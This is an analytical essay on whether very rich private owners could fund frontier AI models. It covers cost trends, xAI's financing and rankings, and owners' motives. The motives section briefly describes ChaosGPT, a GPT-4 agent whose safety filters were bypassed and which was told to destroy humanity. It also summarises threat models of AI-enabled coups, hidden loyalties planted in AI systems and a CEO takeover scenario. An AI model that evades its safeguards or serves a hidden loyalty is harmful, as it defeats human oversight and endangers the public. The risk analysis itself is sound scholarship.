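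Owning a data centre costs more upfront than renting capacity and takes longer. Epoch estimates that a typical one-gigawatt data centre costs $38 billion to build and $0.9 billion a year to operate. Building one takes about two years. But the owner doesn't have to compete for capacity before every training run and can rent out chips it doesn't need. Few individuals could pay for such a site alone, so a very rich person who wants a frontier model would normally start by renting or bring in partners.

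### How fast the frontier is moving away

Cottier and colleagues studied 41 models, each among the ten most compute-intensive at its release, and found that the cost of final training runs had grown by a factor of 2.4 per year since 2016 (90% confidence interval: 2.0 to 2.9). They predicted that the largest run would cost more than $1 billion by 2027.

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) now estimates that the cost of frontier training grows 3.5 times a year. This roughly matches its other figures. Training compute has grown fivefold a year since 2020, and chip performance per dollar has grown about 1.49 times a year since 2023, which together imply that costs grow about 3.4 times a year (5 ÷ 1.49). Costs rose from $40 million for GPT-4 in March 2023 to $490 million for Grok 4 in July 2025, or 2.9 times a year. That is between the earlier estimate and the new one, though two models are too few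 to establish a trend.

Starting from Grok 4's $490 million in mid-2025, the two rates give the following costs for a leading final run.

| Date | At 2.4 times a year | At 3.5 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2026 | $1.2 billion | $1.7 billion |
| Mid-2027 | $2.8 billion | $6.0 billion |
| Mid-2028 | $6.8 billion | $21 billion |
| Mid-2030 | $39 billion | $257 billion |

An owner spending a tenth of their fortune would need to be worth $68 billion to pay for a leading run in mid-2028 at the slower rate of cost growth, and $210 billion at the faster rate. Only five people on the 2026 Forbes list had at least $210 billion. Fortunes grow too, but billionaires' total wealth rose by just 12.8% in 2025, a good year for them.

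The figures for 2030 are probably too high. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* projected that the cost of the leading system's hardware would grow about 1.9 times a year, reaching $200 billion by June 2030. Grok 4's training run cost about 7% as much as the hardware at Colossus. The same percentage of $200 billion is $14 billion, well below even the slower projection. Developers could close part of the gap by training for longer or linking several sites, but they can't do so indefinitely. Epoch doubts that frontier compute can keep growing at its recent pace for more than a few years without an enormous increase in the world economy. The industry's capital spending is already approaching $1 trillion a year. A slowdown would help rich latecomers because the cost of competing with the leaders would rise more slowly.

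### Matching last year's model

The cost of reaching any *fixed* level of performance falls over time, even as the cost of staying at the frontier rises. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2025) uses "compute efficiency" to mean the performance a developer gets per dollar of training compute. It improves when chips provide more computing per dollar and when researchers find methods that need less computing. Training a program to classify images with 93% accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

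Pilz and colleagues distinguish an access effect from a performance effect. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less over time, so more people can afford it. The performance effect is that a given budget buys a better model over time, which benefits the biggest spenders as well. They illustrate both with a hypothetical "Capability X", which a model acquires once its performance passes some threshold. The largest investors reach it first. Companies with moderate budgets reach it later, and eventually small groups and individuals do too, but by then the largest investors have better models.

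GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, gives a rough idea of how quickly the cost of matching a model falls. It cost at least $4.6 million to train, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed that it could match GPT-3's performance for a tenth of the price. If the cost of matching Grok 4 fell as quickly, it would be $49 million by mid-2027. A tenth of any billionaire's fortune would cover that, and Imberg and Shaban counted 3,795 billionaires. Adding R&D compute in Z.ai's proportions would raise the cost to about $400 million, which is a tenth of a $4 billion fortune. More than 700 people have that much. A leading run in mid-2027 would require a fortune of $28 billion at the slower growth rate, which fewer than 278 people have, or $60 billion at the faster one, which fewer than 29 have. These figures don't include the cost of experiments.

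The gap could be wider than this, because the basic model assumes that everyone's spending stays constant and that everyone benefits equally from new methods. Pilz and colleagues acknowledge that the largest investors have increased their spending faster than others and may keep their best methods to themselves. The gap could also shrink, because in some tasks extra performance eventually stops being useful, as happened with programs that read handwritten digits, and the followers then catch up. The basic model also leaves out people who use someone else's AI model through an API or download its weights, and who may never need to train their own.

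The access effect matters most for dangers that begin at a fixed level of capability. The leaders may be able to use their better models for defence, for example to find and repair software flaws before attackers with older models exploit them. Pilz and colleagues warn that this won't work against every danger. A developer with a very capable model that predicts how proteins behave might still fail to find a cure for a toxin that someone else designed with a weaker one.

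## What money bought xAI and what it did not

xAI comes closer than any other company to testing the first two premises, that some private owners can pay for frontier training and that paying is enough to get a frontier model. Musk founded it in 2023, when OpenAI was already seven years old, and it had a frontier model by early 2025. Since then it has fallen behind the leaders, caught up and fallen behind again. It now rents much of its computing power to Anthropic, whose best models are better than its own.

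### From a new company to the frontier

Musk started xAI with eleven co-founders, most of whom had worked at Google, DeepMind, OpenAI or Microsoft. The company released its first model, Grok-1, in November 2023. In 2024 it took over a disused factory in Memphis and installed 100,000 Nvidia GPUs (graphics processing units, the chips most developers use to train their models) as the first part of its Colossus 1 cluster. According to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its public share sale, the cluster was running after 122 days. xAI says doubling it to 200,000 chips took another 92 days.

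SpaceX compares the 122 days with the roughly two years that a 100-megawatt data centre normally takes. This slightly overstates xAI's advantage, because the two-year figure is for an empty site and xAI already had a building. But xAI had the first part of Colossus 2 running in 91 days, so the speed of the first project was not due to luck.

Grok 3 followed in February 2025 and was the first model in Epoch AI's data to exceed 10²⁶ FLOP. SpaceX says that Grok reached frontier-level scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions written by experts, within two years of its first release, and that no other leading developer reported doing so as quickly. The comparison is SpaceX's own and covers only one test. Starting late also has advantages, because a newer company can buy better chips and read what its predecessors published. Still, xAI started with no models and in less than two years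 had trained the largest one known to outsiders.

xAI stopped being a separate company soon afterwards. In March 2025 it merged with X, the social network that Musk had bought as Twitter. SpaceX acquired the combined business on February 2, 2026, and went public on June 12, as reported in Engadget's *SpaceX's first public earnings statement shows the financials of an AI company* (2026). The AI division now calls itself SpaceXAI.

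### Who paid

Most of the money that xAI announced came from outside investors and lenders. It raised $6 billion by selling new shares in May 2024, another $6 billion that December and $20 billion in January 2026. In mid-2025 it raised $10 billion through the bank Morgan Stanley, half of it as debt. Nvidia and AMD, two of the main makers of AI chips, both invested in the December 2024 round and so came to own part of a customer. Musk's car company Tesla disclosed a $2 billion investment in xAI in January 2026.

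Musk's clearest personal contribution was X. In *SpaceX finally files IPO prospectus, reveals revenue is up*, Garfinkle and Oreskovic (2026) compare Musk's placement of X inside xAI, and xAI inside SpaceX, to Russian dolls. The first merger gave xAI about 350 million new posts a day to train on and an audience for Grok.

Some of the borrowing took the form of leases, which let xAI use computing equipment without raising the cash to buy it upfront. The investment firm Valor Equity Partners leases equipment to xAI under three agreements that require payments totaling $20.2 billion. xAI had paid $2.8 billion of this by the end of April 2026. SpaceX or one of its subsidiaries guarantees the payments, and Valor's founder, Antonio Gracias, sits on SpaceX's board.

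SpaceX paid for xAI entirely in shares (Morningstar, *SpaceX's IPO filing*, 2026), so Musk needed no cash for the merger, and xAI's bills passed to SpaceX's shareholders. Because Musk controlled both companies, SpaceX's accounts combine their results even from before the merger. xAI's own investors and lenders therefore paid for most of the 2025 spending in the table below, and SpaceX has paid since February 2026. The figures for 2025 and early 2026 come from the prospectus. Those for the second quarter come from SiliconANGLE (2026) and ICT Business, and those for the third from EconoTimes' *SpaceX AI Segment Posts $7.56 Billion in Revenue, $16.44 Billion in Capex* (2026).

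| Period | AI revenue, including X | AI capital spending |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $3.2 billion | $12.7 billion |
| January to March 2026 | $0.8 billion | $7.7 billion |
| April to June 2026 | $2.6 billion | $15.8 billion |
| July to September 2026 | $7.6 billion | $16.4 billion |

Capital spending over these 21 months totaled $52.7 billion. In November, Epoch AI's price per gigawatt implied a cost of about $60 billion for both Memphis sites. Spending before 2025 and leased equipment may explain part of the difference.

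The AI division also ran an operating loss, which grew from $1.56 billion in 2024 to $6.36 billion in 2025, according to The Decoder's *SpaceX IPO filing shows billions in AI losses*. The SpaceX division made up mainly of Starlink, its satellite internet service, earned an operating profit of $4.4 billion in 2025, which would not have covered the AI loss, let alone the data centres. In the first quarter of 2026, SpaceX's cash fell from $24.75 billion to $15.85 billion, and the company ended the quarter with $29.1 billion of debt.

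The sale of shares in June brought relief. SpaceX expected to receive about $74.4 billion after costs, enough for four and a half quarters of AI capital spending at the latest rate. Musk came out of it with 82.4% of the votes but only about 46% of the shares, even counting some that depend on future targets. When SpaceX loses a dollar on AI, other shareholders bear more than half of the loss.

Musk could probably have paid for all of this alone, since $52.7 billion was about 6% of his fortune on the 2026 Forbes list. He didn't have to, because other people were willing to pay and leave him in control. xAI is therefore good evidence that one person can direct tens of billions of dollars into frontier training, but weak evidence that anyone has yet paid for a frontier laboratory out of a private fortune.

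### Grok against its rivals

The testing company Artificial Analysis combines several tests into a single score, its Intelligence Index. Its article *Grok 4.6 returns SpaceXAI to the intelligence frontier* (August 12, 2026) reports a score of 61 for Grok 4.6, up from 38 for the earlier Grok 4.3. Grok 4.6 tied with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and came just behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 (63) and Claude Fable 5 (62). xAI also charged less than half as much as Anthropic or OpenAI for the same amount of text.

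Its position didn't last. In October Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced a harder version of the index, whose scores are not comparable with the August ones. Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58, and the top five models were all from Anthropic and OpenAI. A Google model came next with 50, so no Grok model in the ranking scored higher than that. No Grok model came first on any of the new index's nine tests.

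In September, Musk rated Grok 4.7 about equal to Claude Opus 5.0 but not to Opus 5.1, and said its handling of material other than text still needed fixing, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 (*马斯克放话：Grok 4.9或能与Astra/Fable同级、Grok 5有望实现AGI*, 2026). Grok 4.7 came out on September 21 (Deutscher, *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades*, 2026). Artificial Analysis had already tested Opus 5.0 by August 12, so by Musk's own rating xAI was at least forty days behind Anthropic.

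On November 10, Musk said that xAI's next model, Grok 4.8, was "not as good" as Claude Opus 5.5, which he called a masterpiece. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival* (2026) also reports that he expected Grok 5 to overtake it within months. His criticism of his own product is more believable than praise would have been, but a remark on social media is not a measurement. Schock's *Grok 4.8* (2026) reports that xAI had announced no release date and published no test results for the model by December 6, so nobody outside the company could check his claim at first.

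Grok 5 will be a better test of premise 2, because most of the $52.7 billion went on equipment that xAI did not have when it trained Grok 3 and Grok 4. SpaceX wrote in June that it was training Grok 5 at Colossus 2. If the model takes the lead and keeps it for a while, premise 2 will look much stronger.

### Renting chips to a competitor

In May 2026, SpaceX agreed to rent Anthropic about 325,000 GPUs, including all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2. Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month, after a lower rate in May and June. The agreements would bring SpaceX about $45 billion if they run their full term, to May 2029. But after the first three months, either company can end them with 90 days' notice, and SpaceX told investors that it could take the capacity back for its own projects.

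At the full price, Anthropic's rent for the third quarter was $3.75 billion, about half of the AI division's revenue. SpaceX also made its first operating profit as a public company that quarter (Gerut, 2026, *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*). Google and the start-up Reflection AI rent computing power from SpaceX too. Rental agreements supplied $1.6 billion of the division's $2.56 billion in second-quarter revenue and most of its growth over the previous year, so The Next Web's *Elon Musk said SpaceX will hit $1trn in revenue by 2030* goes too far in attributing that quarter's revenue almost entirely to renting out GPUs.

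Anthropic's rent would take more than sixteen months to cover the $20.5 billion that SpaceX and xAI spent on AI equipment and buildings in the fifteen months to the end of March, not counting electricity and staff. Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX’s IPO filing* calculated that the rent would repay SpaceX's investment in AI infrastructure in less than a month, but it used a construction cost of $2.7 million per megawatt from an earlier draft of the prospectus. That cost can't include the chips, since Epoch AI's estimate for a complete site is about fourteen times as high.

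The lease is evidence about premise 2, but it can be read in two ways. Morningstar thinks the data centres are valuable, but not because of Grok, since a direct competitor would otherwise be the last company to rent them. On this view, xAI had more chips than it could turn into better models and was short of something else. SpaceX's account is that it has enough capacity for its own models and earns money from the rest. Anthropic was growing fast and needed chips, so SpaceX may have leased the capacity because the price was so high, not necessarily because xAI was short of ideas.

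SpaceX's prospectus predicts that "control of the physical stack" (chips, data centres and power) will determine the future of AI. On either reading, Anthropic's case fits this prediction poorly, because Anthropic had less control of all three than SpaceX did and had the better model. In 2025 Anthropic's total expenses, including staff and serving customers, were about $9.7 billion, while xAI spent $12.7 billion on capital equipment alone. The comparison is rough because equipment lasts for several years, but it suggests that differences in spending explain little of the difference between the two companies' models.

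Anthropic pays up to $15 billion a year for these chips because it needs them. A frontier model requires access to a great deal of compute, but its developer doesn't have to own that compute, and having more than a competitor doesn't guarantee a better model.

### Meta and the well-funded start-ups

Meta is even stronger evidence against the idea that spending decides the outcome. It had run an AI research laboratory for a decade before xAI existed. In June 2025 it paid $14.3 billion for almost half of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and hired Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead a new laboratory. Meta's capital spending for 2025 was $72 billion, nearly six times xAI's, though some of it served Meta's social networks and advertising.

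Meta spent more than almost anyone, but sixteen months after the Scale AI deal, its new Muse Wonder models were not the best available. The stronger version, Muse Wonder Full, led one of the nine tests in the October index, scoring 33% on GDP.pdf, a test of knowledge work. In November, Artificial Analysis gave the ordinary Muse Wonder an overall score of 44, compared with 65 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Even Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI, had scored 46 in October. Meta claims leading results for its new models on tasks that involve many steps and tools, and the full version may do better overall than the ordinary one.

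Younger companies with a few billion dollars have had even less to spend on compute. Reflection AI announced a $2 billion funding round in October 2025, which would cover Anthropic's rent to SpaceX for about seven weeks. A start-up with that budget can train a useful model, but it has to choose its experiments carefully.

Safe Superintelligence is harder to judge. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, co-founded it in 2024, and it had raised about $3 billion by April 2025. It planned to build a system far more capable than any human before selling any products. A laboratory that follows such a plan has no customers or public test scores, so outsiders can't tell whether its money has bought a breakthrough or nothing. Rankings such as the Intelligence Index cover only models that testers can access, so they would also omit a billionaire's private model.

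### What else a leading laboratory needs

A new laboratory has to persuade experienced researchers to join it. Money helps a great deal, and Meta reportedly offered some pay packages worth more than $100 million in 2025. Yet the most sought-after researchers already have money, and may care more about their colleagues, the owner or the purpose of the work. They can also leave, as Daniel Gross did when he left Safe Superintelligence, where he was chief executive, for Meta about a year after co-founding it. xAI has lost many of its founders, and SpaceX's prospectus lists recruiting engineers among its risks.

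Unpublished know-how is difficult to buy because nobody sells it separately. It contributed to Grok 4.6, which scored five points more than Grok 4.5 had just over a month earlier. *Introducing Grok 4.6* (SpaceXAI, 2026) attributes the improvement to a longer supplementary training run, better data and an improved training method. Some of that is compute, but the rest is choices that engineers make and test. An announcement can mention an "improved optimizer" (the algorithm that adjusts the model's weights) without giving competitors enough detail to copy it.

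SpaceX has also tried to buy training data it lacked. In April 2026 it got an option to buy Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor, for $60 billion in shares, and it agreed to the purchase in the following months. It said, among other reasons, that records of how programmers use Cursor would improve Grok's training. The price was higher than SpaceX's AI capital spending for the 21 months, though only part of it was for the data, since Cursor also came with customers and revenue. Few other buyers could have paid for such a purchase with their own shares, and someone who wanted to keep a project secret could hardly make one at all.

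Getting chips takes more than money, because a chip maker with more orders than it can fill decides who waits. Musk had an unusual way to avoid the wait in 2024. CNBC reported from Nvidia's internal emails that he had redirected 12,000 H100 chips from Tesla to X. Musk replied that Tesla had nowhere to switch them on, so they would have sat in a warehouse. SpaceX still worries about shortages and is planning chip factories with Tesla and Intel under the name Terafab, though by June the partners had not settled any specific project, timetable or budget.

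Renting avoids the wait for new chips but makes the renter dependent on the chips' owner. Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month for 325,000 GPUs, or about $5.30 per chip-hour, including storage and networking. That is more than twice the $2 in Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, though some of these chips are newer and do more work in an hour. The owner is also a competitor and can reclaim the chips after 90 days. A less important customer probably could not have gotten better terms.

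Getting power is the slowest part of many data centre projects. SpaceX notes that US electricity generation barely grew between 2008 and 2023, and it presents its planned orbital data centres partly as a way to avoid the shortage. In Memphis, xAI used gas turbines and batteries so that it didn't have to wait for the local grid. Its AI sites had 1.4 gigawatts of computing capacity by the end of June 2026, up from 0.4 a year earlier. So power delayed xAI's sites on the ground much less than it delays most builders.

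Extra money can't always save time, even for a company that has all the other inputs. xAI rewrote much of its software in C and C++ while developing Grok 4.8, replacing widely used tools for training and running models. Musk named the rewrite as one reason Grok 4.8 was late, according to EconoTimes' *Musk Says Grok 4.8 Enters Reinforcement Learning Before Limited Rollout* (2026). He had said in September that training would finish that week. In mid-November he said refinement would take one or two more weeks after a limited release, but that period also passed without a full launch. Such a rewrite may prove useful later, but hiring twice as many programmers might not have shortened it.

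### What a lag of a few months is worth

A laboratory a few months behind the leaders has still built a very powerful model, and it soon reaches any fixed capability level at which a danger begins. Suppose, for illustration, that Claude Opus 5 had been just capable enough to help someone cause a disaster. By Musk's rating, Grok 4.7 would have been about as capable a month or two later, and that delay would matter only if defenders used it well.

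A model with a lower overall score may also have dangerous strengths. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 12 points behind the leader on the October index but came first on Terminal-Bench 4.0, one of the index's two coding tests. Muse Wonder Full's lead on GDP.pdf is another example. Someone who wants a model for one harmful purpose doesn't need the best average score and could concentrate training on the relevant skill. However, none of these tests measures the ability to cause serious harm, so they show only that a follower can lead in a particular skill.

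Know-how also spreads between companies because researchers change employers often. Most of xAI's founders brought experience from older laboratories, but such knowledge starts to go out of date as soon as people leave. A newcomer that hires well can learn how the leaders worked last year, which is enough to follow them closely but probably not enough to overtake them.

AI now does part of the work of building new models. xAI used Grok 4.5 to rewrite many of the worked examples from which Grok 4.6 learned, and used AI models to filter out the bad ones. A company founded today can also rent leading models to write its code, which xAI could do far less in 2023. A newcomer should therefore need fewer researchers. But the leaders benefit too, and they can use their newest models first, so AI help may make any given level of capability quicker to reach without narrowing the gap between newcomers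 and leaders.

These replies are stronger for some motives than for others. An owner who hopes to dominate rivals or get past the best defences needs a model at or near the frontier, and xAI's record suggests that money alone does not keep a company there. But an owner who needs only a very capable model without someone else's safeguards would already have had one with Grok 4.6, and arguably with Grok 3.

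### How typical xAI is

Another billionaire with the same money would lack several things Musk already had. SpaceX's shares were valuable enough to absorb xAI's losses and buy Cursor. X supplied data and users. Between the start of 2024 and April 2026, xAI bought $1 billion of goods and services from Tesla, including large batteries for its data centres. It could also call on investors such as Valor who had known Musk for years and had seen SpaceX survive expensive gambles, which must have made the next one easier to finance.

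Musk's reputation attracts engineers as well as money, though it may also deter some, and there is no way to count how many. He had also been involved in AI for years, having co-founded OpenAI in 2015. A billionaire who made a fortune in shipping or fashion would have to learn whom to hire before offering them more than competitors would.

Timing also helped xAI. When Musk founded the company, the leading model was GPT-4, whose final training run had cost about $40 million. A newcomer in 2026 has to match much more expensive models and compete with companies that already have revenue. Repeating xAI's rise would probably cost more now, even with cheaper chips and better tools.

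But much of what xAI did was unnecessary for someone who only wants a capable model. It built one of the largest computing sites in the world, served a chatbot to more than 100 million people a month and ran a social network. A private owner could instead rent chips, quite possibly from SpaceX, and serve no customers. The owner could also start from another company's published model weights rather than build a model from nothing.

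The results of Chinese developers suggest that Musk's special advantages are useful but not essential. Moonshot AI and Z.ai have both built capable models without a rocket business or a founder with hundreds of billions of dollars. Moonshot's Kimi K3 finished just behind Grok 4.6 in the August ranking. Z.ai spent $216 million on R&D compute in the year to June 2025, though its GLM-5.3 scored only 32 in October, when the leader had 58.

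Among the very rich, Jeff Bezos is the closest parallel to Musk. In November 2025, *The New York Times* reported that he had become joint chief executive of Project Prometheus, an AI start-up with $6.2 billion in funding, partly from Bezos. It had already hired almost 100 people, including researchers from OpenAI, DeepMind and Meta, which shows that other billionaires can also raise money and recruit experienced staff quickly. But Project Prometheus set out to work on engineering and manufacturing, so it could succeed without showing whether Bezos could buy a place among the developers of general-purpose models.

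## What a wealthy owner might want from a frontier model

Most people who pay for a frontier model probably want profit, prestige or a useful product. Premise 3, that some of them intend harm or accept great risks to other people, concerns the exceptions. An owner could become one for any of five reasons:

- Malice: the owner wants to hurt or kill large numbers of people.
- Power-seeking: the owner wants to control a market, a government or a country.
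- Ideological commitment: the owner puts a principle, such as publishing every model, above the consequences.
- Racing: the owner knows that the project is dangerous but goes ahead so that a competitor doesn't win.
- Sincere misjudgment: the owner means well and wrongly believes that the project is safe.

### Evidence for the five motives

Malice is the motive with the weakest evidence. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) gives the example of ChaosGPT. A month after OpenAI released GPT-4, an open-source project bypassed the model's safety filters and turned it into an agent, a program that pursues a goal by itself, with instructions to destroy humanity. It collected research on nuclear weapons and sent tweets. Whether or not its makers were serious, they used a model that somebody else had trained, and they didn't need a fortune. A billionaire who wanted to kill people would have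 little reason to start by founding a frontier laboratory, which takes years and requires hundreds of employees who might discover the plan.

The evidence about power-seeking is better, but much of it comes from a rival. Musk's lawsuit accusing OpenAI of abandoning its charitable mission went to trial in spring 2026. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, testified that Musk had first suggested taking 90% of the equity in its planned for-profit company and had always wanted a majority. *OpenAI boss Sam Altman says Musk wanted control of company* (Hairsine, 2026) reports that when the other founders asked Musk what would happen after his death, he said he might pass OpenAI on to his children. *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (OPB, 2026) quotes Altman as saying that the founders didn't want any one person to control artificial general intelligence (AI at or above human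 level), "no matter how good their intents are".

Altman had reasons to put it that way. He and Musk had both wanted to run OpenAI, and Musk's lawyers cited seven former OpenAI officials who said that Altman wasn't trustworthy. Musk testified that Google had all the money, computers and talent, and that "there was no counterbalance" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). The jury decided only that Musk had sued too late (Axios, *In Musk v. Altman trial, the entire AI industry lost*, 2026), so the verdict doesn't settle whose account of Musk's motives is right. Even if Altman's is, many founders want a majority of a company they are helping to pay for, which is very different from wanting to rule a country.

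At the same trial, one of Musk's lawyers said of the risk of human extinction from AI, "We all could die." Emirates 24/7's *Key takeaways from Musk's testimony at OpenAI trial* reports that the judge found it ironic that Musk was building a company in the same field. The two positions are consistent if Musk thinks that others will build the technology anyway and that his version will be safer. Other laboratories could use the same argument to justify racing at almost any speed.

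*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a survey of 272 experts, who put the likelihood of catastrophic harm at 16.6% from competition between developers or states (95% confidence interval 12.0% to 21.6%) and at 21.0% from the use of AI for weapons and cyberattacks (15.1% to 27.5%). The intervals overlap, so the survey gives little reason to rank one risk above the other. Both categories include governments as well as private owners.

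An ideologically committed owner might publish a dangerous model on principle. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a similar choice in the late 1970s, when staff at *The Progressive*, an American magazine, worked out the mechanism of the hydrogen bomb and published it. Probably only four governments knew the mechanism at the time. The staff accepted that they might help other countries build the bomb, but thought that ending nuclear secrecy was worth it. Few advocates of open weights go that far. The companies that signed July's open letter defended publication by its benefits, which leaves them free to stop publishing when the harm is greater.

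*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* also mentions people who believe in accelerating technology for its own sake, or who think AIs deserve the same freedoms as humans. It calls the wish to see AIs displace humanity "alarmingly common" among leading researchers and technology leaders, though people who hold this view may not be willing to spend billions of dollars on it.

People can do harm through sincere misjudgment, without wishing anyone ill. In 1859 Thomas Austin, a wealthy Australian landowner, imported a dozen or two rabbits for hunting and a touch of home. He reportedly said that they could do little harm, but their descendants ruined large areas of farmland. *Response to the Unilateralist’s Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) adds the example of leaded petrol, which its designers introduced in the 1920s, when governments were in no position to catch the danger.

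### Rare and common traits in a small group

About 700 people may be rich enough to pay for a final training run like Grok 4's, but this example uses 500 as a round number. If one person in a million wants to cause mass harm, the expected number of such people among the 500 is 0.0005. If one in ten would take reckless risks to win a race, the expected number is 50. Both rates are illustrations, since nobody has measured either, but the gap between them is so large that the exact values hardly matter.

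Most reckless projects end harmlessly, so there would be fewer disasters than reckless owners. If every malicious owner caused a disaster, malice would account for 0.0005 expected disasters. Recklessness would account for more if each of the 50 reckless owners had more than a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing one (0.0005 ÷ 50).

The result depends on the size of the group. Among ten million people able to run a downloaded model, the same one-in-a-million rate gives ten who want mass harm. Specialists in misuse therefore have much stronger reason to focus on malice when they consider the general public than when they consider a few hundred potential owners.

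An obvious objection is that the very rich are not a random sample of people. Those who build enormous companies may be unusually ambitious or willing to gamble, and those who go on to found an AI laboratory are a further self-selected group. *Extreme power concentration*, an article by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, argues that people willing to seize power are quite likely to have other bad traits. It also considers that reaching such a position might select for competence, or that someone might take power reluctantly to stop a dangerous race, but finds these possibilities less convincing.

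Selection could change the calculation a good deal. If it made malice a thousand times as common, the expected number of malicious people among 500 would be 0.5. Recklessness could increase at most tenfold, from 50 people to all 500, so strong selection would make malice relatively more important. But a thousandfold increase is hard to believe for a wish to kill strangers, which doesn't help anyone build a business. A tenfold increase in love of power is much easier to believe, since power is part of what a founder gets.

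### AI-enabled coups

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, makes the most detailed case for worrying about power-seeking owners. Even a dictator depends on soldiers and officials, who can refuse orders. Forethought argues that advanced AI could do their work and so remove this dependence. It names the leaders of frontier AI projects, along with heads of state and military officials, as the people most likely to stage a coup, meaning an illegal seizure of control over a state.

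Forethought identifies three risk factors. Institutions could replace staff with AI systems that are openly loyal to one leader. Somebody could give AI systems a hidden loyalty that testers fail to find. Or a few people could have sole use of AI that is much better than everyone else's at strategy, persuasion, hacking or weapons design. Companies can most easily gain this sole use, because their leaders can use a new model before anyone outside. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a study of how companies use their own unreleased models, describes a similar danger, in which an executive and a few trusted researchers get unrestricted access to a new system and gradually start using it for personal ends.

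Supporters' probabilities for this are guesses. In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, a podcast interview, Davidson put the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States, by either a president or a company, at about 10%, but called the number "very made up". Members of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated a 2% to 20% chance that a chief executive becomes dictator of the world, assuming that AI systems themselves do not take over. Their scenario, *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*, also assumes that one company has a commanding lead, that developers can control an AI's goals, that outsiders can't reliably check those goals, and that the chief executive is power-hungry. The group admits there is some tension between assuming that an AI's goals can be set and assuming that they can't be checked.

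One reader of the scenario doubted that quiet manipulation of politics and the media could turn an unlikely ruler into a likely one without the losers noticing. The author replied that the AI in the story was far better at politics than any human. That assumption makes success more plausible, but the scenario depends heavily on it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues more generally that concentrated power isn't a catastrophe by itself, and that anyone who predicts a catastrophe has to explain how the influence becomes harmful and why the available means of correction fail.

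Davidson sees obstacles for a company. Unlike a president, who can demand loyal AI systems openly and claim legal authority, a company has to keep its scheme secret, possibly for years. Better tests may expose the scheme later, and armies inspect what they buy. All three risk factors require AI much more capable than the systems of April 2025, when Forethought published its report, and the first two also require governments or armies to hand over important work to AI.

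The argument also applies more to the leaders of the best laboratories than to rich people in general. Forethought considers the risk much higher if one project is far ahead, and several companies now compete closely at the frontier. An owner whose model is a few months behind would face opponents with better AI. The people best placed to attempt a coup may therefore be the executives of leading laboratories, even if they run them with other people's money.

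Davidson thinks chief executives are quite likely to want somewhat more power. He cites Musk, whom he accuses of altering Grok's instructions to promote political views Musk favours. Davidson is much less sure that any chief executive would take an extreme step. Forethought suggests that leaders might consider seizing power only if they saw a clear opportunity. If so, premises 3 and 4 are connected, because good oversight would prevent some people from ever intending to seize power.

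### The unilateralist's curse

A group of owners can cause a disaster even if all of them mean well. Bostrom and colleagues imagine several people who can each take a step that affects everybody, such as publishing a secret. Each person estimates the step's value to the common good and acts if the estimate is positive. If the step is harmful, most of them may see this, but it will still be taken if just one person wrongly thinks it is beneficial. Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse, after the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who has most overestimated what the item is worth.

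Let V be the true value of the step, and suppose that each person's estimate is V plus a random error. If V is negative, the chance p that one person wrongly goes ahead is the chance that the error is larger than −V. If n people make independent errors, the chance that at least one goes ahead is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each person independently has a 5% chance of taking a harmful step because they misjudge it as beneficial, the chance that at least one of them takes it is 23% for five people and 64% for twenty. People are more likely to make this mistake when the step is less harmful. In an example from Bostrom and colleagues, the step's true value is −1, and people's errors in estimating it follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Each person then has a 16% chance of taking the step, and with four people the chance that at least one does is about 50%.

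For AI, the step might be publishing the weights of a dangerous model. Rising costs keep n, the number of capable developers, small at the frontier, but more developers can reach any fixed level of capability as its price falls. Going from five capable developers to twenty would nearly triple the risk in the 5% example, even if the newcomers were as careful as the first five.

The formula depends on the errors being independent, and AI developers' errors probably aren't. Developers read the same research, hire each other's staff and may rely on the same safety tests. If they all made identical errors, P would stay at 5% however many developers there were. Suppose instead that in one case out of ten, a misleading test result gives each developer a 41% chance of going ahead, while in the other nine the chance is 1%. The average is still 5%, but P falls to 14% for five developers and 26% for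 twenty. But when the test misleads, several developers are likely to go ahead together.

Developers also react to each other. If one publishes a dangerous model, the others may decide that holding back is pointless, or they may see the damage and stop. The independent model leaves out both reactions. It also assumes that developers' ability to build frontier AI is unrelated to their opinion of it, but people who think it is a bad idea mostly don't found laboratories. Bostrom and colleagues raise this problem when they discuss who should vote on a risky project. The people able to carry it out may be those who already favoured it, so even a majority among them could be a poor guide.

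Bostrom and colleagues propose that people in this situation should become less willing to act alone. They could pool their information, wait for a majority, or demand stronger evidence as the group grows. In 1974, American microbiologists agreed to pause certain recombinant DNA experiments until they had discussed the dangers, and the pause lasted until a conference at Asilomar produced guidelines in February 1975. This kind of restraint works for people who want to serve the common good, but an owner who is racing or seeking power doesn't have that reason to hold back.

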